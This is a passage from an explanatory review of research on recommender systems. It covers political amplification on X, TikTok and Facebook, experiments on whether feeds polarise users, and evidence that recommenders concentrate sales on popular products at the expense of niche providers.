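All the major parties gained reach from ranking. One reason may be that the ranked feed included some posts from accounts that users didn't follow. In six of the seven countries, the largest mainstream party on the right gained significantly more than its counterpart on the left. In Germany there was no significant difference. The gap was widest in Canada, where amplification was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. In Britain, amplification was 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. Parties on the far left and far right generally gained less than moderate ones, contrary to the common belief that these algorithms amplify the extremes more.

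But when Huszár and colleagues looked at individual politicians, they found no significant link between party and amplification. Both results can be true because politicians' audiences overlap. Suppose two members of a party each reach the same 100 people in the chronological feed, and ranking doubles each member's audience to 200. The party's amplification is 100% if both members reach the same 200 people, but 300% if they reach 400 different people between them. The right-wing parties may have gained more because ranking showed their politicians' tweets to more varied audiences. A recommender could therefore satisfy a fairness rule for individual politicians while badly violating one for parties.

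The results for American news outlets depended on who rated the outlets' politics. With one set of ratings, the algorithm amplified partisan outlets more than centrist ones, and right-wing outlets slightly more than left-wing ones. With another, the main difference was that it amplified strongly left-wing outlets relatively little.

The experiment's estimate of the algorithm's effect is probably too low, because people with the chronological feed still saw posts that ranked-feed users had found and shared. The experiment also took place before Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022.

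Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, ran an experiment on the platform under its new owner in the summer of 2023, without the company's involvement. Hundreds of participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in both their algorithmic and their chronological feeds. The researchers could therefore compare what the same person would see in each:

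| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| With conservative content | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| With liberal content | 32.0% | 33.0% |

Conservative content gained more than liberal content, but the largest change was the drop in news. Liberal and conservative outlets both lost more than half of their share, so their politics can't be the main reason. A more likely reason is that the algorithm favours posts that get a strong reaction. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average as those in the chronological feed. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) also reports that news outlets dominated Twitter's chronological feed much more than its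 ranked one.

### Audits around elections

More recent studies have often used artificial accounts that imitate users. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) describes 120 of them on X before the 2024 American presidential election. Some followed mostly left-leaning or mostly right-leaning sources, some followed a balanced mix, and some followed nobody. According to a summary in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), right-leaning accounts benefited most when X showed posts from accounts that users did not follow. A 2021 audit of Twitter, described in the same paper, gives some evidence of one-sided feeds, because the algorithm increased exposure to niche partisan accounts and reduced exposure to bipartisan sources.

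Grabowicz (2025), in *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election*, reports that politicians from the SPD, the centre-left party then leading the government, appeared in X's recommended feed 12 times less often than they posted. Much like the catalogue-share target, this comparison bases the fair share of exposure on the number of posts. It doesn't show whether X treated the SPD's posts differently from equally appealing ones by other parties, because a party that posts a lot of dull material will get less than that share under any algorithm that follows users' interests.

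The largest of the election audits concerns TikTok, where people mostly watch what the algorithm chooses. In *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) completed 323 week-long runs between April and November 2024. On the first day, most of the accounts watched up to 400 videos favouring one party. For the next six days, they watched whatever TikTok recommended.

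Both Democratic and Republican accounts got more videos favouring their own side than accounts with no political history did. Viewing alone was therefore enough to make the feed more partisan. But Republican accounts got about 11.5% more videos favouring their own side than Democratic accounts did, while Democratic accounts got about 7.5% more from the opposing side. (The paper also gives the first figure as 11.8%.)

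Most of the opposing content that Democratic accounts saw was criticism of Democrats. They received anti-Democratic videos at a rate of 14.2%, whereas Republican accounts received anti-Republican videos at a rate of 5.8%. Videos supporting the opposing party were rare for both, at 2.9% for Democratic accounts and 2.3% for Republican accounts. A feed can therefore include content from the other side but little that argues in that side's favour.

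Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether the videos' popularity could explain the imbalance, using likes, comments, views and follower counts. The imbalance was substantially larger than these figures predicted. But TikTok also has private data on how people respond, so the test can't rule out that the algorithm simply follows users' reactions. The starting videos also came from different kinds of channels. Eight of the 12 Democratic channels belonged to office-holders, while the Republican ones more often belonged to independent creators, and TikTok may have treated these as different interests.

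Artificial accounts show how a system responds to a particular pattern of behaviour, but not how many people behave that way. The Google studies have a similar limitation, since they used automated searches:

| Audit | Artificial users | Main differences from real users |
|---|---|---|
| Trielli and Diakopoulos, Google, 2017 | A browser with no history | Real users may have a search history and be logged in |
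| Fischer and colleagues, Google News, published 2020 | Searches set to each county | Fixed terms, with the word "near" and a place name added |
| *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, X, 2024 | 120 accounts | They followed only media and political accounts, if any |
| Grabowicz, X, before the 2025 German election | Two accounts | Identical except for name and gender, and following 64 politicians |
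| Ibrahim and colleagues, TikTok, 2024 | 323 one-week runs | All aged 22 to 24, with a partisan first day and no long history |

The Google searches are probably the closest to ordinary use, because many people type a politician's name and read the first few results. The two German accounts are the weakest basis for generalising. The TikTok accounts are a reasonable guide to the first week of a new user who starts by watching hundreds of partisan videos, but a long-standing user who mostly watches cooking videos might see something quite different.

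### How a recommender learns left from right

A recommender can produce one-sided feeds without any information about politics. Faverjon, Cointet and Ramaciotti (2026), in *How do recommender systems learn political opinions*, showed how this happens with matrix factorisation, the method that describes users and items by a few hidden traits. They used the links that nearly 40,000 French Twitter users had shared, in a dataset built from users identified in 2019. The system learned only how often each person had shared links to each website. It then predicted a user's interest in a site as

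Predicted interest = sum over traits of (user's score on the trait × site's score on the trait)

The traits have no meaning at first. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions come close to what people shared. Suppose Chloé and Denis share links to two left-wing sites, while Élodie and Farid share links to two right-wing ones. With two traits, the system can reproduce this pattern exactly by giving Chloé, Denis and the left-wing sites a score of 1 on the first trait and 0 on the second, and giving Élodie, Farid and the right-wing sites the reverse.

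Chloé's predicted interest in a left-wing site is 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1, and in a right-wing site it is 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0. If a new user shares one of the left-wing sites, the system will recommend the other. One trait now corresponds to being left-wing, although nobody labelled any person or site.

The real model was most accurate with 12 traits. To find out what they represented, Faverjon and colleagues estimated each user's politics separately, from the politicians that person followed. For each position on a left-right scale they then calculated

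(average trait score at that position − average trait score of all users) / standard deviation of the trait scores

and averaged the size of the result over the whole scale. Two traits stood out, with values of 0.94 and 0.59. One of them picked out people on the left and the other people on the right. The highest values for age and gender, on any of the 12 traits, were only 0.16 and 0.14. Websites followed the same pattern, with left-wing outlets scoring high on one of the two political traits and right-wing outlets on the other.

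The researchers then gradually removed the two political traits from the calculation. Recommendations became more centrist for every group, and the share of correct predictions, initially 0.35, fell by 0.02 to 0.11 depending on the group. Large mainstream outlets replaced the partisan ones, so the lists became less politically varied and users did not see more from the other side. Making the feeds less one-sided had reduced the reach of smaller partisan outlets, so an attempt to fix one kind of narrowing can make the other worse.

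These users all followed several politicians, so they were more political than most people. The model also learned from what they shared, which may be more partisan than what they read. The model was not X's own algorithm, although X also ranks posts by multiplying learned scores for users and content. X has far more data, so its system probably picks up users' politics too.

### Users' own choices

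People also narrow their own feeds by choosing friends, accounts to follow and articles to read. *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook*, a Facebook study of 10.1 million American users, tried to separate these choices from the effect of ranking. Facebook (2015) reported that, among users who had stated their politics, on average 23% of friends were on the opposing side. Of the serious news that friends shared, 29.5% cut across political lines, compared with 28.9% of what users saw and 24.9% of what they clicked on. Ranking therefore reduced this share by 0.6 percentage points, and users' clicks reduced it by another 4.0.

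This comparison somewhat overstates the role of choice. The algorithm orders the feed, so part of the drop between seeing and clicking may be due to position bias.

González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook*, made a similar comparison for 208 million American users during the 2020 election. Liberal and conservative audiences were already far apart in the news they could have seen, further apart in what they did see, and further still in what they engaged with. The pattern was also lopsided, with a substantial part of the news on Facebook reaching only conservatives.

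Nobody reads everything that friends and followed pages post, so any feed has to leave some of it out. To blame the algorithm for the increase in partisan segregation between what people could have seen and what they saw, we would need to know whether a different feed would have been less one-sided. *Are algorithmic bias claims supported*, a 2023 letter in *Science*, argues that ranking did not increase partisan segregation overall. *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, a longer version of the argument, cites an experiment from the same election in which Facebook's ranked feed showed less political content from like-minded sources than a chronological feed did. I find this the better test because it compares two feeds that people could use.

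Researchers also disagree about whether to measure audiences by website or by article. Suppose 100 liberals and 100 conservatives read the same news website, but the liberals all read an article about climate change and the conservatives all read one about crime. The website's audience is evenly split even though the two groups read different articles. Studies that measure audiences only by website can therefore understate how much the news people read differs.

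An early audit of YouTube, summarised in *Intelligent Systems, Vulnerable Minds*, found that recommendations often led from moderately far-right channels to more extreme ones. After YouTube changed its algorithm around 2019, some researchers found that the site directed viewers towards mainstream media instead. An audit like the early one maps the recommendations a site offers, but viewers may ignore them or reach extreme channels by other routes.

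Gauthier and colleagues' recordings of X from 2023 show more clearly how users' own choices affect the political posts they see. In chronological feeds, which contained only accounts users followed, 5.4% of political posts were conservative for Democrats and 52.4% for Republicans and independents. The algorithm raised these figures to 9.3% and 54.2%, which narrowed the gap slightly, from 47.0 to 44.9 percentage points. Almost all of the difference between the two groups was already present in the chronological feeds. However, the algorithm did favour activists from each user's own side.

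*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026) suggests that Democrats may have seen more conservative posts partly because they often reply to posts they object to, and the algorithm then shows them more posts like those. The researchers say this explanation still needs a causal test.

But the algorithm also affects users' choices. Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned people to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks. Among 556 people who had previously used the chronological feed, 11.7% of those switched to the algorithmic feed followed conservative accounts at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. In a smaller group who ran the browser extension, the share of posts from conservative accounts in the chronological feed was 9.0 percentage points higher for people who had been switched than for those who had not. This suggests that the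 switch would still affect what people saw if they went back to the chronological feed.

People who switched from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one showed no significant change in the accounts they followed. About three-quarters of participants had used the algorithmic feed before the experiment, so their chronological feeds probably already included accounts the algorithm had introduced. Comparing the two feeds at one moment counts those accounts as the user's own choice and so understates the algorithm's influence.

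## Does the political mix of a feed make people more polarised?

Changing how much of a feed comes from each political side has had little measurable effect on people's opinions or on their feelings about opponents. Researchers who cut Facebook users' exposure to like-minded sources by a third for three months found no change in either. Two experiments on X did find effects, but one moved hostile posts up or down the feed, and the other switched on the whole ranking algorithm. None of these experiments aimed to make exposure fairer to political providers.

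### What counts as polarisation

Ideological and affective polarisation can change independently. Suppose voters place themselves on a scale from 0 (far left) to 10 (far right), and rate the other party's supporters on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 degrees (cold) to 100 (warm). If voters on the left move from 4 to 2 and voters on the right from 6 to 8, but both groups still rate each other at 40 degrees, only ideological polarisation has grown. If nobody's position changes but the ratings drop to 20 degrees, only affective polarisation has grown. If everyone moves one point to the right, neither kind of polarisation has grown, although the next election may have a different winner.

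People's posts are a poor guide to either kind of polarisation. In *Rational Silence and False Polarization*, Sarkar and Hadfield (2024) model users who decide whether to state their opinion and how fiercely. Fierce language from opponents makes speaking up less rewarding, and moderates are the most likely to stay silent. The remaining posts make the population look more polarised, although nobody in the model has changed their opinion.

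Some computer scientists use the word for a property of the recommender's own predictions. Rastegarpanah, Gummadi and Crovella (2019), in *Fighting Fire with Fire*, define it as

Polarisation = (1 / d) × sum over items j of the variance of predicted ratings for item j

where d is the number of items. If the system predicts that two users would give a film five stars and two others would give it one star, the variance for that film is 4. If it predicts three stars from all four users, the variance is 0.

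Rastegarpanah and colleagues calculated this score for 1,000 films and 1,000 users from a MovieLens dataset, using matrix factorisation. With the same users, films and known ratings, the score was 0.2 under one choice of settings and 0.55 under another that was almost equally accurate. The researchers then added invented users, equal in number to 1% of the real ones, with ratings designed to lower the score. It fell from 0.55 to 0.29, although no real users had changed their opinions or seen a new recommendation.

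A change in this number is therefore not direct evidence about society. A high score may just mean that some people love horror films and others hate them. Rastegarpanah and colleagues regard a very low score as undesirable too, since it can mean that the system treats everyone's tastes as the same. A change in the score could matter indirectly, because the invented users also changed the top recommendation for 84% of real users, but only a study of people could show whether that affects their opinions. The paper also measures fairness, but by how accurately the system predicts ratings, not by how much exposure providers get.

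### When a recommender polarises in theory

It seems natural that people who hear mostly from their own side will become more extreme. Dandekar, Goel and Lee (2012), in *Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization*, showed that this doesn't follow if people simply average the opinions they hear. Their model gives each person an opinion x between 0 and 1. In its simplest version, where people give their own past opinion no separate weight, they update it by the rule

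new x = x^b × s / (x^b × s + (1 − x)^b × (1 − s))

Here, s is the average opinion of the person's friends, and b measures biased assimilation, the tendency to readily accept evidence that supports one's opinion and look for faults in the rest.

Suppose two groups of equal size hold opinions of 0.7 and 0.3, and three quarters of each person's friends belong to their own group. The friends of someone at 0.7 then have an average opinion of 0.6. This person moves to 0.6, closer to the other group, if b = 0, but to 0.78, further away, if b = 1. With repeated updating, the two groups end up at 1 and 0 whenever b is at least 1. In this example they reach agreement if b is below 0.5, and for values in between they keep disagreeing without reaching the extremes.

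Dandekar and colleagues then replaced the friends with a recommender. Each user owns some red books and some blue ones, which could stand for left-wing and right-wing books, and can buy only what the system recommends. Unbiased users accept both colours equally often. A biased user whose books are 70% red accepts 70% of red recommendations and 30% of blue ones. The recommender polarises this user if the next book they accept has more than a 70% chance of being red.

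The researchers analysed three simplified algorithms. SimpleSALSA picks a random book that the user owns, then a random owner of that book, then a random book from that owner's shelf. SimpleICF picks a random book that the user owns and recommends the one most similar to it, judged by who owns both. SimplePPR repeats SimpleSALSA's search many times and recommends the book that comes up most often. If people who own a given red book have 60% red books on average, and the same holds for blue, the model gives these results for a user with 70% red books:

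| Algorithm | Chance that it recommends red | Chance that an accepted book is red, unbiased user | Chance that an accepted book is red, biased user |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleSALSA | 54% | 54% | 73% |
| SimpleICF | 70% | 70% | 84% |
| SimplePPR | 100% | 100% | 100% |

SimpleSALSA and SimpleICF polarise only users who are biased in how they accept recommendations. SimplePPR also polarises unbiased users, because red books come up slightly more often than blue ones in its searches and it recommends only the book that comes up most often.

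The model treats the mix of books on someone's shelf as their opinion, so a socialist who buys a conservative's memoir counts as having moved to the right. It shows only what could happen. The results of simulations based on real networks also vary with the algorithm. Sarkar and Hadfield describe one that used Twitter interactions among French members of parliament, in which two algorithms increased polarisation and a third reduced it.

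### Experiments that changed the political mix

The largest test on a real platform ran around the 2020 American presidential election. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) studied 23,377 Facebook users who had agreed to take part. From 24 September to 23 December, Facebook showed a randomly chosen half of them posts from friends, pages and groups on their own political side lower in their feeds. Like-minded sources supplied 36.2% of what these users saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group. Neutral sources filled more of the freed space, rising from 25.6% to 35.9%, while opposing sources rose from 20.7% to 27.9%.

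Surveys after the election found no measurable effect on any of eight sets of attitudes, including ideological extremity and affective polarisation. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, where a standard deviation is roughly how far a typical answer is from the average. They also found no effects in particular groups, such as people with extreme views or little knowledge of politics.

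One likely reason is that Facebook showed people little politics. On a typical day, users in the control group saw 143 posts from like-minded sources, and users in the treatment group saw 92. But political posts made up only about 7% of what the median Facebook user saw. If the same share of the missing posts was political, the treatment removed three or four like-minded political posts a day. Most people also get political information from television, friends and other websites.

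The experiment also couldn't remove the effects of years of earlier Facebook use. For ethical reasons, the researchers tested only a reduction in like-minded content, and an increase might have a stronger effect. The team included staff from Meta, which owns Facebook, but the academics had the final say over the analysis and Meta could not block publication.

During the same election, Guess and colleagues (2023) replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. According to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, they measured affective polarisation between two weeks and three months after the experiment started and found no significant effect. Gauthier and colleagues note that this was the result even though the political content people saw changed substantially.

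In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a site that looked like YouTube and filled it with real YouTube videos. They recruited 8,883 people for four experiments. In the first three, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose up to four more from lists of recommendations. Some participants saw lists in which three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched, while the others saw evenly balanced lists. The average session lasted 23 minutes.

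The slanted lists changed what people watched. Liberals who got them chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often than other liberals did, and conservatives who got them chose conservative videos 12 points more often than other conservatives did. Attitudes hardly moved, with two exceptions in the third experiment. On a scale from 0 to 1, slanted lists made conservatives' views of the minimum wage 0.03 more conservative. They also moved moderates' views by 0.05 if the first video was conservative, the same as if a fifth of moderates had moved one step on every five-point question.

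The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole", in which recommendations become steadily more extreme. Participants watched a fixed series of videos about the minimum wage, and whether the videos grew more extreme made no detectable difference to their views. For moderates, whether the series was liberal or conservative mattered more. Such videos may still have effects that build up over months or years, or large effects on a few vulnerable people, which the experiments could not detect.

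These results also provide a rough check on Dandekar and colleagues' assumption that users are biased. Liberals and conservatives chose videos from their own side 4 to 5 percentage points more often than they would have by choosing at random. In the model, if a biased user whose books were 70% red got equal numbers of red and blue recommendations, 70% of the books they bought would be red, 20 points more than for an unbiased user. Real viewers may be biased in the way the model requires, but much less strongly.

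### Experiments on X

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, changed how much hostile content people saw. In the summer of 2024, they recruited American X users whose feeds contained some politics, and 1,256 completed the study. A browser extension sent each participant's feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight features, such as animosity towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four counted as hostile.

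The study lasted ten days, and the extension changed the feeds only in the last seven. In one experiment, it pushed hostile posts far down the feed, so participants saw 91% fewer of them than the control group. Their feelings about supporters of the other party became 2.11 degrees warmer on the feeling thermometer. In a parallel experiment, the extension added hostile posts, and feelings became 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each effect to about three years of change in partisan hostility in the United States. Democrats and Republicans responded similarly.

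This is good evidence that ranking can change affective polarisation, although the estimates are imprecise. The true warming effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, and the researchers measured it the day after the experiment ended, so we don't know how long it lasted. It's also hard to be sure that hostility was the cause. About a third of the political posts in these feeds were hostile, so moving those posts down also made the feeds less political. The posts added in the parallel experiment agreed with the participant's own views, so they made those feeds more one-sided as well as more hostile.

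Gauthier and colleagues' seven-week experiment with X's algorithmic and chronological feeds also measured political attitudes. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 1,206 had used the chronological feed before. Switching some of this group to the algorithmic feed moved their views on policy and current events to the right by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, 25.2% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed. Those who switched were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

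Neither affective polarisation nor party identification changed significantly. A shift to the right doesn't necessarily increase ideological polarisation either, since the distance between left and right stays the same if everyone moves equally. However, the effect on views of the Trump investigations seemed to be concentrated among his more loyal supporters, which would move them further from everyone else.

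Switching the algorithm off for people who were used to it had no significant effect on any of these attitudes, probably because they still followed the accounts it had led them to.

### Why the results differ

The experiments changed different things for different lengths of time:

| Experiment | Length | What changed | Political opinions | Affective polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nyhan and colleagues | 3 months | Less from like-minded sources | No measurable effect | No measurable effect |
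| Liu and colleagues, first three experiments | About 23 minutes | Political slant of recommended videos | Two small effects | No consistent effect |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 7 days | Fewer or more hostile posts | Not reported | Change of 2 to 2.5 degrees |
| Gauthier and colleagues, algorithm on | 7 weeks | Whole feed | Shift to the right | No significant effect |
| Gauthier and colleagues, algorithm off | 7 weeks | Whole feed | No significant effect | No significant effect |

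Length of exposure alone can't explain the pattern, because an effect appeared on X after a week but not on Facebook after three months. It could still explain why Liu and colleagues found so little. All of these experiments are short compared with the years people spend on a platform. The University of St.Gallen, where one of Gauthier's co-authors works, suggests that opinions on current issues can shift quickly, while deeper political identities may take much longer than a few weeks to change.

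The hostility of posts may matter more than which side they come from. The Facebook experiment reduced uncivil posts only slightly, from 3.15% to 2.81% of what people saw, or about one fewer a day. In Piccardi and colleagues' study, participants viewed an average of 158 posts a day, and about 17 of these were hostile before the treatment. A 91% reduction would remove about 15 a day. The two studies defined such content differently, but the difference in reductions is large enough to make this explanation plausible.

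It would also mean that a feed can increase dislike by showing people the other side. Piccardi and colleagues report that showing people more content from political opponents reduced polarisation in one experiment and increased it in another. If X promotes posts that users argue with, it will tend to show them the opponents who annoy them most. Petrova (2026), in *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values*, describes this as a frustrating loop that affects left-leaning users most.

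Hostility doesn't fully explain polarisation, though. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* describes a Twitter experiment in which people felt worse about their political opponents just after reading posts chosen by the ranking algorithm than after reading chronological ones. Yet Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on affective polarisation after seven weeks. The immediate reaction may fade, or other changes may offset the hostile posts, since the algorithmic feed also contained more entertainment.

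The two parts of Gauthier and colleagues' experiment are easier to reconcile with each other, and with the Facebook and Instagram results, if a ranked feed's effects last after it is switched off. Most people in these studies had already used a ranked feed for a long time. If its main effect came early, by changing which accounts they followed or what they believed, switching it off later would change little. Finding no effect from switching off an algorithm is therefore weak evidence that it never had one.

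All of these experiments also compared individuals while everyone else on the platform carried on as before, so they would miss any effect that a ranking algorithm has on everyone at once. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people learn from ranking which messages spread and gradually change what they post. If politicians and activists have become angrier because angry posts do well, someone who switches to a chronological feed will still see the angrier posts.

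The wider literature has the same gap between exposure and attitudes. In the 60 studies Sadiq and Shukla reviewed, the evidence about polarisation was less direct than that about exposure, and the results were mixed. Simulations tended to find more potential for polarisation than experiments with real users, and much of the research covered only short periods. Only 14 studies directly traced a feedback loop. The review covers work up to 2025, so it does not include the published version of Gauthier and colleagues' experiment.

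### Fairness to political providers

None of these experiments tested provider fairness, and no other experiment on political attitudes seems to have done so. To test it, researchers would have to give some outlets, parties or politicians a fairer share of exposure in one group's feeds, keep those feeds otherwise similar to a second group's, and compare the two groups' attitudes.

Nyhan and colleagues changed how much users saw of each source according to whether it matched their politics, which can leave the balance between liberal and conservative providers unchanged. Suppose 100 liberals and 100 conservatives each see 100 posts a day, with 54 from an outlet on their own side, 20 from one on the other side and 26 from neutral sources. Each partisan outlet gets 7,400 views a day. If the numbers change to 36, 28 and 36, each outlet loses 1,000 views to neutral sources, but the two still have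 equal exposure, at 6,400 views each.

Gauthier and colleagues' experiment came closer, because news organisations' share of posts in the algorithmic feed was less than half their share in the chronological one. But the algorithmic feed also contained more posts from activists and entertainment accounts, so the effect of losing news cannot be isolated. Liu and colleagues varied the viewpoints of videos, not the shares of the channels that made them, and Piccardi and colleagues ranked posts by hostility, regardless of who wrote them.

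So no experiment directly supports the claim that neglecting provider fairness polarises politics. The null results don't refute it either, because those experiments tested something else. If hostility is what matters, the effect of fairer exposure would depend on what the neglected providers post. Suppose large outlets get 90% of exposure and small ones 10%, and that 10% of the large outlets' posts and 20% of the small outlets' posts are hostile. Dividing exposure equally between the two groups would raise the hostile share of the feed from 11% to 15%. If the two hostility rates were swapped, it would lower that share from 19% to 15%.

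## Do recommenders steer demand away from new and small businesses?

Common recommenders can concentrate sales on products that already sell well. In a two-week experiment with more than a million shoppers, collaborative filtering made sales less evenly spread than they were with no recommendations. Sales may become more evenly spread when a shop replaces a bestseller list with personalised recommendations. These studies measure product sales, so they are only indirect evidence about small businesses and even weaker evidence about new ones.

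### Small, new and unpopular providers

A provider can be small (with few staff or low revenue), new to the market, or unpopular on a particular platform. These often go together, but not always:

| Provider | Small | New | Unpopular on the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| A potter with a 20-year-old workshop and few online sales | Yes | No | Yes |
| A start-up whose first product has become a hit | Yes | Yes | No |
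| A multinational launching a brand of tea | No | Only the brand | Yes |
| A large publisher with a list of slow-selling old novels | No | No | Yes |

Only the last column directly affects collaborative filtering, which is as likely to under-recommend the multinational's tea as the potter's bowls, although the multinational can afford to advertise until the tea has enough buyers. If a study of these four found that unpopular products were losing sales, those sales would be lost by the potter, the multinational and the publisher, only one of which is small and none of which is a new business.

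### More variety for each buyer, less overall

Recommendations can introduce every customer to something new and still concentrate sales. Suppose three people each buy four bags of coffee a month from three roasters, A, B and C. A recommender then starts suggesting the roasters that sell best:

| | Maya | Noor | Oskar | Total sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 4 A | 4 B | 1 A, 3 C | 5 A, 4 B, 3 C |
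| After | 3 A, 1 B | 2 A, 2 B | 2 A, 1 B, 1 C | 7 A, 4 B, 1 C |

The recommender has led each of the three customers to buy from one more roaster than before. But A's share of sales has risen from 42% to 58%, C has lost two of its three sales, and the Gini coefficient has risen from 0.11 to 0.33.

Fleder and Hosanagar (2009), in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, showed how this can happen. They began with a model of two products in which every customer buys one or the other. Without recommendations, a customer chooses the first product with probability p. The recommender suggests whichever product has sold more among similar customers, and customers accept the suggestion with probability r. In the long run, the first product's share of sales settles at

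p × (1 − r) + r, if it ends up as the recommended product

p × (1 − r), if the other one does

If p is 70% and r is 50%, the first product ends up with either 85% or 35% of sales. It gets the larger share about 73% of the time, and otherwise early luck gives the other product the lead. A less popular product can win, but only if enough people would have bought it anyway. When customers accept a quarter of recommendations, a product can keep the lead only if more than a third of customers would choose it unprompted, and few newcomers have that much demand.

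Fleder and Hosanagar then simulated 50 customers and 50 products. Each customer knew several mainstream products and a few others close to their own tastes. One recommender suggested whatever was most popular among similar customers. Another did the same but discounted products that were popular with everybody, which people in the industry had described as common practice. These are the averages over 1,000 simulations of each:

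| | No recommendations | Standard recommender | Popular products discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of sales | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Products each customer knew | 5.98 | 6.33 | 6.79 |
| Different products each customer bought | 1.67 | 1.47 | 1.83 |

As in the coffee example, the recommender that gave less weight to popular products led individuals to buy a wider range, while total sales became slightly more concentrated. The standard recommender also concentrated total sales, but it narrowed the range that individuals bought.

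The small increase from 0.72 to 0.74 is not a firm result. Sales became less concentrated in 17% of the simulations with that recommender. They also became slightly less concentrated on average when recommendations only told customers that a product existed, without making them more likely to choose it, or when customers had a strong desire for variety.

Some products with middling sales became hits under both recommenders, but products with almost no sales tended to lose the few they had under the standard one. That is a bad sign for newcomers, though the simulation did not test how they would fare, since all 50 products were on sale from the start and no firm entered or left.

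### An experiment with a million shoppers

Lee and Hosanagar (2017), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, tested the prediction on the Canadian website of one of North America's five largest retailers. For two weeks in August 2013, about a tenth of visitors saw a panel of products that people who viewed the same item had also viewed. Another tenth saw a panel of products that people who bought the item had also bought. The rest saw no panel. The experiment covered 1,138,238 users and 82,290 products.

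Both panels made purchases more concentrated, and the purchase-based panel had the larger effect. The retailer sorted its products into hundreds of narrow subcategories, such as speakers. With the purchase-based panel, the largest subcategory accounted for 5.6% of purchases, compared with 2.2% without recommendations, and the five largest accounted for 14.5%, compared with 10.0%.

The pattern was fairly consistent across the shop. The purchase-based panel raised the Gini coefficient in 15 of 16 departments, although only seven of the increases were statistically significant. The view-based panel raised it in 12, and four of those increases were significant. When Lee and Hosanagar compared individual products instead of subcategories, the increase was significant in every department.

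Individual shoppers showed no consistent change in the variety of what they bought, but this is weak evidence either way because most buyers bought only one item during the two weeks. People who saw the purchase-based panel did buy from more subcategories, and they tended to add the same ones. For example, individuals' film purchases became more varied, but film purchases overall became more concentrated because comedy took a much larger share.

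Lee and Hosanagar also report that niche products sold more in absolute terms and lost only market share, but their other results make this doubtful. The difference matters to a small firm, which can survive with a smaller share of a larger market. Subcategories outside the top quarter made up 18.5% of purchases without recommendations and 16.0% with the purchase-based panel. Purchases per user rose by only 5%, so for every 100 purchases in the group without recommendations, sales in these less popular subcategories fell from 18.5 to about 16.8. The calculations may have used different samples, but on these figures the less popular subcategories lost sales as well as market share.

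The experiment is strong evidence that these recommenders can concentrate sales. It is much weaker evidence about the effect on businesses, because Lee and Hosanagar did not count sales by supplier or report results for newly launched products. The system learned from the 60 days before the experiment and updated every three days, so a product launched halfway through would have had little time to build a record.

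They advise producers of niche goods to deliberately get their products into the data. A publisher could offer readers of a popular book a discount on a new one on the same subject, so that the system learns to connect the two. A large publisher can afford that discount more easily than a self-published author can.

### Compared with what?

Fleder and Hosanagar also tested some simpler recommendations in their simulation. Adding them to the earlier results shows how much depends on the baseline:

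| What customers see | Gini coefficient of sales |
|---|---|
| The product with the lowest sales | 0.45 |
| The product with median sales | 0.61 |
| No recommendations | 0.72 |
| Personalised recommendations, popular products discounted | 0.74 |
| Standard personalised recommendations | 0.81 |
| The bestselling product | 0.81 |
| A list of the five bestsellers | 0.85 |

Introducing the standard recommender raises the coefficient by 0.09 in a shop that had no recommendations, but lowers it by 0.04 in a shop that had a list of five bestsellers. A critic who says that recommenders hurt niche products and a retailer who says that they help could therefore both be right, if they are comparing the recommender with different alternatives.

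Lee and Hosanagar used a shop without recommendations as their baseline. They argue that a list of the shop's overall bestsellers would be mostly irrelevant on a page about one product, and say they know of no retailer that shows one there. That baseline is reasonable for a panel that a shop can leave out. It works less well for a page listing every kettle on sale, because some kettle has to come first. The realistic alternatives to a personalised order there include sorting by sales, price or rating.

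*Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings* describes a large randomised experiment in which an online retailer replaced a uniform bestseller-based ranking with personalised ones. Shoppers searched more and bought more. A uniform ranking puts the same products at the top for everyone, while personalised rankings can show other products near the top to the people most likely to want them. That should help niche products, although an increase in total purchases doesn't by itself show which suppliers gained.

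Hotels are a useful comparison because many are separate businesses. *The Personalization Paradox* (Kaye, 2025) uses click records from Expedia Group, a travel company. It describes a "long-tail effect", in which personalised recommendations help travellers find hotels that suit them better, but also a trade-off with price competition. For example, a remote inn with no television that is shown mainly to people looking for silence would compete less directly with the big hotels in town and have less reason to cut its prices. The inn would benefit, and its guests would get a better match but might pay more.

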